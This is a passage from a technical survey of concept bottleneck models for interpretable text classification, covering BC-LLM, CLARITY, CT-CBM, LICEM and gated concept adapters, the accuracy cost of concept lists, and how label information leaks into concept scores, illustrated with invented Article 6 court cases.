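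*Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) predicts labels using only the similarity between texts and concepts, for tasks with too few examples to train a separate model.

### Treating the list as uncertain

Each of the methods above produces a single list of concepts, even when another list would predict almost as well. A reader may then assume that the chosen concepts are the ones that matter and that the missing ones are irrelevant. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, which instead produces many short lists and reports how often each concept appears in them.

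Each list contains a fixed number of questions, most with yes-or-no answers. The program first asks a language model to extract key phrases from every text and to write an initial list. It then takes the questions one at a time and considers replacing each of them:

1. It drops the question and splits the training texts at random, for example into halves.
2. On the first half, it finds the key phrases that best predict the label once the remaining questions have been taken into account.
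3. The language model reads those phrases and proposes replacement questions. Given "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
4. The language model answers the proposed questions for each text.
5. The program uses the second half to decide whether to accept a replacement.

In the basic version, with one proposed question, the probability of accepting it is:

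min(1, *p*(labels in second half | new list) / *p*(labels in second half | old list))

The program also treats the labels in the first half as known when it calculates both probabilities. It always accepts the new list if that list makes the labels in the second half twice as probable, and accepts it half the time if it makes them half as probable. Occasionally accepting a worse list keeps the search from settling on the first reasonable one. Judging proposals on texts that weren't used to generate them filters out bad suggestions. Feng and colleagues proved that, under certain statistical conditions and with enough data, the procedure converges on the lists that predict best, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. The proof concerns prediction, so it doesn't show that the chosen concepts cause the outcome.

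In one experiment, a hospital had a model that used laboratory results and other tabular data to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted. Feng and colleagues trained BC-LLM on 1,000 patients to add four concepts from the clinical notes. These are concepts it found, with the share of sampled lists in which each appeared:

| Does the note mention the patient having... | Share of lists |
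|---|---|
| a history of drug use | 0.76 |
| a complex medical history | 0.59 |
| hypertension | 0.47 |
| heart failure with reduced ejection fraction | 0.47 |
| uncontrolled diabetes | 0.41 |
| a history of frequent hospital admissions | 0.29 |
| scheduled outpatient follow-up appointments | 0.29 |
| multiple medications prescribed | 0.12 |
| a stable condition at discharge | 0.12 |
| substance dependence | 0.06 |

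A concept's share of the lists may understate its importance. "Substance dependence" appears in only 6% of lists, but it overlaps with much of "a history of drug use", and a list seldom needs both. The questions also vary in quality. A doctor can check hypertension against the file, but two doctors could easily disagree about what makes a medical history complex.

The extended model reached an AUC of 0.64 on 500 other patients, compared with 0.60 for the hospital's original model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random readmitted patient above a random patient who was not readmitted, and guessing gives 0.5. The extended model's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance. Two other methods that used a language model to find concepts scored 0.59. Feng and colleagues did not compare these results with a neural network trained on the notes.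 They did make such a comparison on bird photographs, where BC-LLM classified 68.0% of images correctly and a standard network 66.4%.

Four clinicians rated the concepts' relevance to readmission on a scale from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and the other models' concepts averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians also noticed that the hospital could act on some of the concepts, for example by making sure that patients leave with a follow-up appointment.

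A test with known answers gives stronger evidence that the search works. Feng and colleagues took real clinical notes and generated artificial outcomes from five questions about alcohol, smoking, recreational drugs, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted these outcomes as well as a model given the five questions from the start. As the number of notes rose from 100 to 800, its lists focused more on these five topics. Real outcomes seldom depend on five clear questions, so this test was easier than most applications would be.

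### Letting experts choose the words

When experts already have a vocabulary, they can supply the concepts and leave only the scoring to a language model. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate). Its classifier, the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model, uses adjectives such as "derogatory", "sexist", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory". Social scientists compiled these from the research literature and extended the list themselves.

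For each adjective, the program asks Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, whether the word "describes the content of the following text". It does not let Llama write an answer. Before producing any word, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program reads these probabilities and adds up the ones for "Yes", "yes", "YES" and similar tokens. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.15 and "YES" 0.01, the score for the adjective is 0.76. (The numbers are invented.)

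Reading the probabilities makes the score repeatable, whereas a written answer can change between runs because language models normally choose tokens partly at random. It also requires a model with accessible probabilities, so Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues used an open-weight one. The score still measures how likely Llama is to answer "yes", which has no fixed relation to how derogatory a comment is or to the share of people who would call it derogatory.

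The wording of the prompt also matters. Telling Llama to answer as a linguist, a content moderator or another kind of expert barely changed its scores, which correlated at about 0.9 across roles. Adding a definition of the adjective changed them much more. Scores with and without definitions correlated at 0.63 on one dataset and 0.59 on another, and the classifier was slightly less accurate with them. Legal concepts depend on their definitions, so a legal tool would need this kind of test before anyone relied on its scores.

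The label predictor is a small neural network. It multiplies each adjective's score by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on all the adjectives' scores, and then combines the results. The explanation lists the adjectives with the highest scores after the multiplication. As in the X-ray model, users cannot see how much each adjective counted towards the label.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tested the model on five datasets from social media and other sources and scored it by the average F1 over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The concept model averaged 0.685, and the best black box, a large version of the multilingual network XLM-RoBERTa, averaged 0.713. The concept model was ahead on two datasets, by about 0.01 on each. It did worst on sorting counter speech by strategy, such as humour or questions, with 0.630 against 0.746. GPT-4o with five labelled examples in the prompt averaged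 0.660.

The same task showed the limits of adjectives as explanations. Fifteen colleagues of the researchers judged the top five adjectives for a series of replies. They rated 62% of the adjectives relevant when the reply relied on facts, but only 25% when it asked a question. Adjectives describe tone better than they describe what a reply does. A list for legal cases would need to be mostly events and circumstances, which adjectives rarely capture.

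Llama also mixed up the comment it was scoring with the message that comment replied to. In one example, it rated an insulting comment "sexist" because of the earlier message. Case files describe the conduct of several parties, so a model that made a similar mistake could attribute the authorities' delay to the applicant.

### Tying a concept to a passage

A bare score of 0.8 for "inactive authorities" doesn't help a lawyer find the relevant part of a long judgment. Text Bottleneck Models address this by prompting GPT-4 for the supporting words along with the answer, so a review rated "wide variety" comes with the snippet "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed". A user can check the snippet quickly. But because GPT-4 produces it alongside the answer, the snippet may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached that answer.

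CLARITY, a model by Bailleux and colleagues, adds a selector in front of the concept predictor. The selector marks words in the text as the rationale, and the concept predictor uses only those words. Training encourages the selector to choose short, unbroken passages, which make up about 20% of the text in the best setting.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities. The first is the label error. The second is the number of times the selection starts or stops, which discourages selecting scattered words. The third grows when concepts are similar, and the fourth grows when the passage is too long or too many concepts are active.

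The extra step barely changed accuracy. With BERT as the underlying network, CLARITY scored within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary BERT on all four datasets compared, including CEBaB, where CLARITY scored 79.1% and BERT scored 78.9%.

To test whether the passages were faithful, Bailleux and colleagues deleted the rest of the text and ran the model again. On average over five datasets, the prediction stayed the same in 88% of cases with passages containing 20% of the text, and in 92% with passages containing 30%. The prediction can change because BERT-type networks read the whole text before the selector chooses words, so the numbers that represent a selected word can carry information from outside the passage. The most common reason for failure, in 42% of failed cases, was that the model had relied on context that the passage left out.

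The concepts are the weak part of CLARITY's design. The model learns them from the task labels alone, so they are numbered rather than named. Concept 12 was strongly active whether a review concerned food, service, ambiance or noise, which suggests that it represents general approval. The ten most active concepts always appeared in exactly the same reviews, although training was supposed to keep them distinct. In four of the five reviews the researchers examined, changing any one of the top concepts had almost no effect on the prediction. Users can therefore see which parts of a text the model used, but not what its concepts mean.

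Text Bottleneck Models have the opposite problem, because their concepts are readable but their supporting passages are unverified. Developers could combine the strengths of both approaches by asking a language model for a named concept and its supporting passage, then deleting the passage and asking again. If the score for "inactive authorities" stayed the same without the paragraph describing three years without a hearing, that paragraph would not be the basis for the score, or at least not the only one. The test would roughly double the number of questions per case.

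### Model calls and expert time

The methods differ widely in how much work they require from people and from language models, both during training and for each new text.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Source of the training scores | Language-model calls per new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | People and ChatGPT | People and ChatGPT | None |
| Text Bottleneck Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | One per concept, up to 30 |
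| Sun and colleagues | ChatGPT | Embedding model and class labels | None |
| BC-LLM | GPT-4o models | GPT-4o models | At least one |
| Speech Concept Bottleneck Model | Social scientists | Llama | One per adjective |

"None" means a smaller network, such as BERT, has learned to produce the scores itself. Running that network takes little compute, but its scores can contain both errors from its training labels and new errors.

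The number of calls grows quickly when each call covers one concept in one text. DBpedia has 560,000 training texts, and Sun and colleagues wrote 476 concepts for it, so labelling every text for every concept would take 266,560,000 calls. In their tests, Llama 3 took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 of the texts, while the embedding model scored all 560,000 in about 1.7 hours. Text Bottleneck Models avoided the problem by using small datasets. With 250 training texts and 30 rounds, the method makes at most 7,500 scoring calls.

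BC-LLM makes fewer calls to the language model by scoring only the questions it is considering. The total is roughly texts × questions per list × passes through the list, which for the readmission model is 1,000 × 4 × 5, or 20,000 calls. Scoring the same texts on a ready-made list of several hundred questions, with a separate call for each question about each text, would take several hundred thousand.

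Another way to reduce the number of language model calls is to ask all the questions about a text at once. In *ClinStructor*, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) had a language model read 1,000 intensive care notes and suggest 20 questions for each. They merged the duplicates, kept the 50 questions with the highest total importance and had the model answer all 50 in a single prompt per note. Processing their 10,166 notes therefore took about 10,166 calls instead of the 508,300 needed to ask each question separately. A smaller language model then predicted from the answers whether the patient would die. The best version reached an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.889 for the best model trained on the full notes. Because this last step uses a language model to interpret free-text answers, it is less transparent than a linear label predictor.

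A small language model can also create the concept labels, as in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, where Bhan, Choho and colleagues use neither human annotators nor a large model.

Experts still have to check whether the scores are right. Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with those of crowd workers and found that they matched 89% of the time for the median concept in restaurant reviews, but only 55% in fake news. Developers therefore need human labels from their own field to know whether the method is reliable there. For the Article 6 model, a lawyer could label 100 cases on the four concepts and compare the results with the language model's scores. This would take 400 judgments instead of 46,000 and would show which concepts the language model can score well enough to use.

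## How much accuracy do concepts cost?

A concept model can score every concept correctly and still predict worse than a black box, because the label predictor never sees the rest of the text. It is certain to lose nothing only if the label is independent of the text given the concepts:

*p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) = *p*(*y* | *c*)

Here *x* is the text, *c* the concept scores and *y* the label. The condition means that someone who knows the scores would learn nothing more about the label by reading the text. A list of concepts that meets this condition is called complete. Few real lists are complete, so in practice the question is how much the missing information matters.

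### Where the loss comes from

The Article 6 model has no concept for the length of the proceedings. Suppose 100 cases have identical scores on its four concepts, and the Court decided them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Length of proceedings | Cases | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five years | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Five years or less | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 34 |

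The concept model has to give all 100 cases the same label. Its best choice is "violation", which is right 66 times. A model that also reads the dates can predict a violation in the long cases and no violation in the others, which is right 54 + 28 = 82 times. The missing concept lowers accuracy by 16 points, and no change to the weights can recover them.

An omission does not always reduce accuracy. If the Court had found a violation in 24 of the 40 shorter cases, "violation" would be the best prediction for both groups, and both models would be right 78 times. But the concept model would give every applicant a probability of 0.78, even though the true rates for the two groups were 0.90 and 0.60. A lawyer deciding whether to bring a claim would want to know which rate applied.

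Accuracy also falls when the concept predictor makes mistakes, or when the label predictor is too simple to combine the scores properly. Developers can check whether the concept list is the problem by giving a flexible label predictor the correct scores. If the predictor still does worse than the black box, the list is probably incomplete. But good accuracy does not prove that a list is complete, because soft scores can leak information about the label.

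### Rudin's claim and the kind of data it concerns

Rudin argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table listing each defendant's age and number of previous convictions. On such data, she argues, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once developers have prepared the data carefully.

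A text has no such columns, so a concept model has to create them by scoring the text, which can lose information. Rudin could therefore be right about the second step, from scores to label, even if the whole model is less accurate than a black box. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) note in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* that concept lists for language tasks are often incomplete.

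In experiments on text, concept models match black-box models on some datasets and score several points lower on others. Researchers have tried to reduce this loss by adjusting the weights for each text, searching for a more complete list of concepts, and reading concepts from more of the network.

### LICEM computes new weights for each text

De Santis and colleagues call their model a Linearly Interpretable Concept Embedding Model, or LICEM. It produces a linear equation over the concepts, like the logistic regression in the Article 6 example, but a neural network chooses the weights afresh for every text:

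*ŷ* = σ(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*)

As before, σ converts the total into a probability, and *b* is the constant.

In their example, a drug review mentions a side effect but adds that most other medications cause it too. A model with fixed weights counts "side effects" heavily against the drug and labels the review negative. LICEM gives "side effects" a small weight in this review and "effective" a larger one, so it labels the review positive.

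LICEM represents each concept by a vector, a list of numbers computed from the text, and derives both the concept's score and its weight from that vector. The vectors come from an earlier design in *Concept Embedding Models* by Zarlenga et al., which reported accuracy equal to or better than that of standard networks. In that design, the label predictor works directly on the vectors, whose individual numbers a reader can't interpret. LICEM instead applies the weights to the concept scores, which are readable. Training also penalises large weights and constants to keep the equations short.

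*Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, compared the approach with several alternatives. The concept models in the table all learned from concept labels that a language model supplied. "Boosted trees" are large sets of decision trees that can combine the same concept scores in complicated ways, but people can't easily read them.

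| Dataset | Black box | Fixed linear weights | Boosted trees | LICEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 88.8% | 62.1% | 74.4% | 90.0% |
| Italian comments | 75.7% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 74.3% |
| Drug reviews | 63.7% | 33.1% | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Posts about depression | 97.2% | 50.3% | 86.9% | 96.5% |

LICEM's accuracy is within two points of the black-box model's on every dataset. The model with fixed linear weights is far less accurate, but those figures probably exaggerate how much accuracy an ordinary bottleneck loses. When De Santis and colleagues trained on human concept labels instead, the fixed-weight model's accuracy varied by 7 to 10 points between runs, and it varied almost as much when a small neural network replaced the linear predictor. Training problems therefore seem to explain part of the gap.

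The boosted trees are a better guide to how much information the scores contain. On the posts about depression, they reached 86.9% accuracy using scores for six concepts, including hopelessness and fatigue. With the same six concepts, LICEM reached 96.5%. Much of the difference probably came from information in the vectors that was missing from the scores.

LICEM is harder to interpret because its weights can change from case to case. In the Article 6 example, the score of 0.9 for "delay by the applicant" had a weight of −2.0, and the probability of a violation was 0.50. If LICEM reduced the weight to −0.5, the probability would rise to 0.79. That might be sensible, since the applicant's conduct can't excuse the authorities' inactivity. But nobody could see why the delay counted for so little, because the reason would be in the vector. Another applicant with identical scores could get a different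 weight and a different prediction.

The equation is still faithful in the narrow sense that the model does add up those terms. But its result now depends on the text through more than the named scores, so LICEM is not strictly a concept bottleneck model. A lawyer could not learn from a single table of weights how the software treats delay in general.

*CLMN* (Yang, 2025) relaxes the bottleneck further by giving the final classifier the text's own features alongside the concepts. A separate part of the model produces logical rules over the concepts, but Yang acknowledges that a classifier using the rules alone would perform badly. Because the decision rests partly on other information, a reader of the rules has the same difficulty as with a post-hoc explanation.

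### CT-CBM adds concepts until the list is nearly complete

Bhan and colleagues keep the bottleneck and try to find a sufficient list of concepts. Their method, CT-CBM, starts with a trained classifier. A small language model, Gemma-2-9B, generates topics for each text, and CT-CBM groups similar topics into candidate concepts.

The program ranks candidate concepts by multiplying how strongly each one influences the original classifier by how accurately a simple linear rule can detect it in the classifier's internal values. Detection accuracy matters because an important concept is of little use if the model cannot score it. The program then selects enough concepts for at least 99% of the training texts to contain at least one, preferring concepts that tend to occur in different texts.

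In each round, the method trains the model with a parallel residual path. This path runs from the classifier's internal values straight to the label, bypassing the concepts:

label scores = contribution of the concepts + contribution of the residual path

The residual path supplies whatever information the concepts lack. It also reduces leakage during training, because information about the label no longer has to pass through the concept scores. If accuracy falls sharply without the path, the list still lacks needed information, and the program adds more concepts. Once the model without the path reaches at least 95% of the performance of the model with it, the program stops adding concepts and removes the path.

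"Complete" is therefore approximate here. If the model with the residual path classified 60% of texts correctly, the program could stop once the concepts alone reached 57%.

The table shows results with BERT as the original classifier. Ledgar is a collection of contract provisions sorted by subject.

| Dataset | BERT | CT-CBM | Concepts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 |
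| Movie Genre | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 |
| Ledgar | 95.6% | 96.1% | 13 |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 15 |

With fewer than 20 concepts, CT-CBM beat BERT or came within half a point of it on four of the datasets, but it scored six points lower than BERT on Medical Abstracts. Longer concept lists did not solve the problem. Bhan and colleagues also tested the methods of Tan and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues on Medical Abstracts, with 57 concepts each, and these scored 56.7% and 57.9%, respectively.

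Poor concept scores may explain part of the loss. With the larger network DeBERTa, the gap shrank to 2.6 points, while the F1 of the concept scores rose from 62.3 to 76.5. However, Bhan and colleagues calculated F1 against labels from Gemma, so it does not show how often a doctor would agree with the scores.

CT-CBM stays more readable than LICEM because the finished model has a short list of concepts and one fixed set of weights, so a reader can see how each concept counts in every case. But when Bhan and colleagues used a less resource-intensive way to label the concepts in AG News, the F1 of the concept scores fell from 74.5 to 52.1, while the model still classified 91.1% of the articles correctly. With concept scores that unreliable, some of the model's accuracy probably comes from leakage.

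### Gated concept adapters read concepts from several layers

A neural network processes a text in layers, each transforming the previous layer's values. Most concept models compute their concept scores from the last layer. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, November 2026) describes a model that computes them from many layers, so that users can see which layers the evidence comes from.

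At each layer, a small module converts each token's values into a set of concept values. A gate multiplies each concept value by a number between 0 and 1, so a concept can be off for one word and on for another. The module then takes a weighted average over the tokens. The label predictor weights the layers differently for each label and combines the concept values linearly. With RoBERTa, the model has 12 layers and 56 concept values per layer, or 672 in total.

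Training uses only the task labels. Penalties reduce the number of concepts used for each text and discourage duplicates. Afterwards, two language models propose names for each concept based on the phrases that activate it most, and a third chooses between the names.

Ranjbar and colleagues tested the model on online comments labelled with 28 emotions, comments labelled for toxicity, and AG News articles labelled with four topics. They also trained a variant in two stages, first training the whole network as a black box, then freezing it and adding the concept modules.

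| Task | Measure | Black box | Trained together | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Average F1 over 28 labels | 52.3 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| Toxicity | F1 on the main label | 71.6 | 70.8 | not tested |
| Toxicity | Average F1 over six labels | 59.4 | 57.9 | not tested |
| News topics | Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% |

The concept models lost almost no F1 on news topics and little on toxicity, but the emotion model lost 6.4 points when its parts were trained together. Most of that loss came from rare emotions, which count as much as common ones in the average over labels. The next table gives the average change in F1 compared with the black box.

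| Test examples per emotion | Emotions | Trained together | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 8 | −12.4 | −4.9 |
| 100 to 249 | 12 | −4.6 | −0.05 |
| 250 to 499 | 6 | −3.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 or more | 2 | −2.9 | −0.2 |

Rarity does not fully explain the losses. Fear and desire had similar numbers of test examples, 78 and 83, but fear lost 2.8 points and desire lost 12.4. Remorse had even fewer examples and lost only 2.2. Comments that express fear or remorse often contain words or phrases such as "scared" or "I'm sorry", which may make them easier to capture in a few concepts. This explanation is tentative because results for single rare labels are noisy.

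The penalties did not cause the loss, since a version with the same modules but no penalties scored 45.1, slightly below the full model's 45.9. A more likely cause is the restriction to concept values or the difficulty of training the modules along with the network.

The frozen variant recovers most of the accuracy, but its concepts may explain less. The network learns to predict the emotions before the modules are added, and the label predictor then relies mainly on the last layers. The concept values could therefore partly reflect a prediction the network has already made.

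To check whether the label predictor depends on the concept values, Ranjbar and colleagues ranked them by their contribution to a label:

contribution = weight of the layer × concept value × weight of the concept

Setting the ten highest values to zero lowered the probability of the label by an average of 0.28 on emotions and 0.35 on toxicity. Removing ten values at random lowered it by 0.001 and 0.003, respectively.

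The test confirms that the label predictor uses the concept values, but the contrast is less impressive than it looks because the procedure selects the largest contributions and most of the others are small. The version without penalties had a larger drop on emotions (0.37) than the full model, although its concepts overlapped more. A large drop is therefore weak evidence that people can understand the concepts.

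This repair is the hardest of the three for a user to interpret, because there are hundreds of values spread over many layers and language models named the concepts after training. In an automated audit of 300 concepts, the evidence fully supported 65% of the names. One concept named "Politics" responded mainly to phrases about sports and injuries, such as "Champions League" and "knee".

Some accuracy may be worth giving up. Toxicity classifiers often react to the mere mention of an identity group, so Ranjbar and colleagues adjusted how much each concept value counted, without retraining the network. Before the adjustment, swapping one group for another in a comment changed the log-odds of toxicity by 0.45 on average; afterward, the average change was 0.24. F1 on the main label fell by about one point. A moderation team might accept that exchange, but an average accuracy figure would show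 only the loss.

### Asking a language model for the label

Developers who lack training data can skip the concepts and ask a language model for the label. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, October 2026) compares this with a concept model whose ten yes-or-no questions improve over several rounds.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the questions and answered them for each text. A logistic regression then learned to predict the label from the answers. In each round, Claude received the classifier's errors, the share of texts in each class that got a "yes" to each question, and the change in accuracy when each question was removed. Claude kept the useful questions and replaced the others, and the program accepted the new list only if it improved cross-validation accuracy.

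| Task | Word counts | First ten questions | Evolved questions | Claude asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions (7 classes) | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

On news topics, Claude did better without the questions, presumably because the task is already clear from names such as "Sports". On credit risk, Claude did no better than guessing when asked directly. It classified 77% to 85% of all applicants as at risk of default, depending on the sample, although only half were. It recognised at most 26% of the applicants who were not at risk. The model with evolved questions recognised the two classes about equally well.

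Butler and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy can hide such a bias and that developers should check each class separately. That advice is sound, but it does not require concepts, since anyone can count how often a black box gives each answer. Concepts help after that, because people can check and dispute the answers to individual questions. For example, one of the evolved questions is whether an applicant uses more than 40% of the available revolving credit, and a loan officer can check the answer against the file.

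The results are weaker evidence of how using concepts affects accuracy than the table suggests. The concept models learned from about 400 labelled examples, whereas Claude had none when it answered directly, and Butler and colleagues did not train a black box on the same examples. Each test set had only about 100 cases, so the difference on emotions amounts to two or three cases. The credit data began as a table of numbers, which the researchers converted into text. Rudin's claim is about structured data of this kind, but the experiment does not test it because the researchers did not train a complex model on the original table. A newer language model might also do better when asked directly.

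### Which tasks lose the most

Concept models lose little accuracy when there are few classes and a few recognisable features separate them, as with news topics, contract provisions and the main toxicity label. But having few classes is not enough on its own. Medical Abstracts has only five, including a general category for conditions that fit none of the others, and every concept model in that comparison lost about five points or more with BERT.

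Concept-based models lose a lot of accuracy when labels are rare or when almost any detail could matter. A rare label gives the model few examples to learn the concepts from. When almost any detail could matter, a fixed list of concepts may omit the one that decides the next text's label, even if examples are plentiful. Fake news detection has this problem, and Text Bottleneck Models lost the most accuracy on that task. An extreme case is predicting a missing verb, where any word in the vocabulary could be the answer. With gated concept adapters, the share of cases in which the right verb was among the model's ten best guesses fell from 86.8% to 80.9%.

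None of these experiments involved predicting a court's decision, so they bear on law only indirectly. Complaints about lengthy proceedings resemble the easier tasks, since there are two possible outcomes and the Court names its criteria. Predicting which of many Convention articles a state violated is more like the emotion task, because some articles seldom come up. Under Article 10, the Court asks whether a restriction on speech was "necessary in a democratic society", and the answer can depend on circumstances missing from any list of concepts written in advance. Models built on legal factors offer a more direct test of these expectations. Comparisons between these models and a black box need to include results for each article, since a small average loss in accuracy could hide a large one for applicants who rely on a rarely used right.

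## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A concept model can predict labels well even when its concept scores are poor, as CT-CBM did on AG News. Such a model probably relies on something in the scores other than the named concepts.

Knab and colleagues distinguish what a concept means from how a model detects it. People settle the meaning when they choose a name and a definition, but the concept predictor determines what the concept's score measures. The score may leak information about the label. It may also measure the wrong thing if the training labels were wrong or the predictor relies on features that only correlate with the concept.

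### How label information gets into a score

The Article 6 model has no concept for the length of the proceedings. In two hypothetical cases, again with invented numbers, the authorities were inactive and the other three scores match the original example. One case lasted seven years, and the Court found a violation. The other lasted 18 months, and the Court found none. If the concept predictor gives both cases 0.8 for "inactive authorities", both get a probability of 0.50. Joint training can separate them by giving them different scores for that concept.

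| | Seven years | 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "inactive authorities" | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Probability of a violation | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Probability after a lawyer sets the score to 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

"Inactive authorities" has a weight of 3.0, so raising or lowering its score by 0.15 raises or lowers the log-odds by 0.45. The model now gets both cases right, although the four named facts are the same in each.

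With the usual loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, this change lowers the label loss for the two cases from 1.39 to 0.99. It raises the concept loss only from 0.45 to 0.48, because the annotators recorded the authorities as inactive in both cases and both scores are still above one half. The change therefore lowers the joint training loss unless λ is greater than about 11.

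Sequential training gives *g* no such incentive, since *g* learns the concepts before *f* is trained. But its scores may still vary with the length of the proceedings. A longer case usually has more paragraphs about periods without a hearing, which could raise *g*'s score for inactivity by the authorities. *f* can then learn from these scores that 0.95 tends to go with a violation and 0.65 does not. With independent training, *f* learns only from the annotators' values, so it cannot learn this pattern, although differences between soft scores still change its output.

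The leak makes the explanation misleading. According to the model's table, the authorities' inactivity added 2.85 to the log-odds in the long case and 1.95 in the short one. A lawyer would conclude that the authorities had been less idle in the short case, when the real difference was duration.

The same problem affects interventions. Suppose the lawyer reads the file of the short case, confirms that the authorities were inactive and sets the score to 1. The probability rises from 0.39 to 0.65, so a correct intervention turns a right prediction into a wrong one. The long case would also get 0.65, because the intervention removes the only information about how long the proceedings took.

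### What the experiments found

Leakage can occur without joint training, and even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about the answer. A predictor using the true values would be right half the time. The model, trained sequentially with soft scores, was right 69% of the time.

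This happens because a soft score depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does and so get a slightly higher score, even though neither is a 4. The label predictor can use such differences to infer roughly what the image looks like.

Mahinpei and colleagues then tried concepts with no meaning. For each concept, they divided the space of possible images at random, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The table shows how often models using these random concepts correctly classified a digit as odd or even.

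| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores did better throughout, but predictions from 100 hard values were still right 78% of the time, because the answers to many arbitrary yes-or-no questions together narrow down what an image contains. Text models with long concept lists, such as those of Sun and colleagues, may have the same problem. High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is therefore weak evidence that those concepts are the right ones.

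Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When one of those two is positive and the other negative, the third decides the label, so a predictor given only the true values of the two concepts can be right at most 75% of the time. Jointly trained models were right more than 90% of the time when λ was 0.1 or less, because their two concept scores also contained information about the third number.

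*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports a similar result on the knee X-rays. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The predictor's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, not much worse than their 0.42 with all ten concepts. A score that measured only one clinical sign could not have predicted the grade so well. The independent models' errors were much closer to those of the predictor that received true values.

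The damage to concept scores can be extreme. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a joint model on the bird photographs with λ at 0.01. It identified the species in 82.1% of test images but got all 112 concepts right in 0.1% of them. Correcting joint models' concept scores made their predictions worse, and the models still misidentified birds when the researchers supplied the correct value of every concept. Corrections had helped joint bird models in Koh and colleagues' experiments, so the damage is not inevitable and probably depends on details of the training.

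These experiments used images, synthetic data and, in one case, tables of hospital measurements, but no text. The same mechanism should apply to text, because it requires only that a score can take more values than the concept has. It is less certain how much text models leak. The AG News result suggests that they do leak, but its concept labels came from a language model.

### Measuring leakage

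Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores hold about the label beyond what the true concept values reveal:

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

Here *c* stands for the true concept values, *ĉ* for the model's scores, *y* for the label, and *H* for the remaining uncertainty about the label. An analyst estimates the two terms by training one classifier to predict the label from the true values alone and another to predict it from the true values and the scores together. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's average loss on new cases minus the second's. If the losses are 0.69 and 0.49, the estimated leakage is 0.20. It is about zero if the scores contain no information about the label beyond what the true values provide.

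Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount, but they also depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, although the true amount of information cannot be negative.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how many points more accurate the model is than the best possible predictor given the true concept values. In the odd-or-even test, that is 69 − 50 = 19 points. If the model is less accurate than that predictor, the measure is zero, but the model may still leak. With all ten X-ray concepts, the predictor given true values had an error of 0.16 and the joint model had an error of 0.42, so this kind of comparison would not detect leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues detected the leak only when they tested one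 concept at a time.

Both measures require correct concept labels and treat those labels as the whole meaning of the concept. If annotators record "inactive authorities" as yes or no, a score that correctly distinguishes three years of inactivity from six months will help predict the outcome, and the measures will count that as leakage. A lawyer would say the score measures the concept more precisely. Developers should therefore have annotators record the degree of a concept wherever the degree matters in law.

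### Remedies and their limits

Hard scores remove the fine differences that carry most of the leaked information. Havasi and colleagues combined them with independent training, and built a version that predicts the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions for each new one. This version can learn, for example, that an animal with fur does not have scales. The table shows their results on the bird photographs.

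| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
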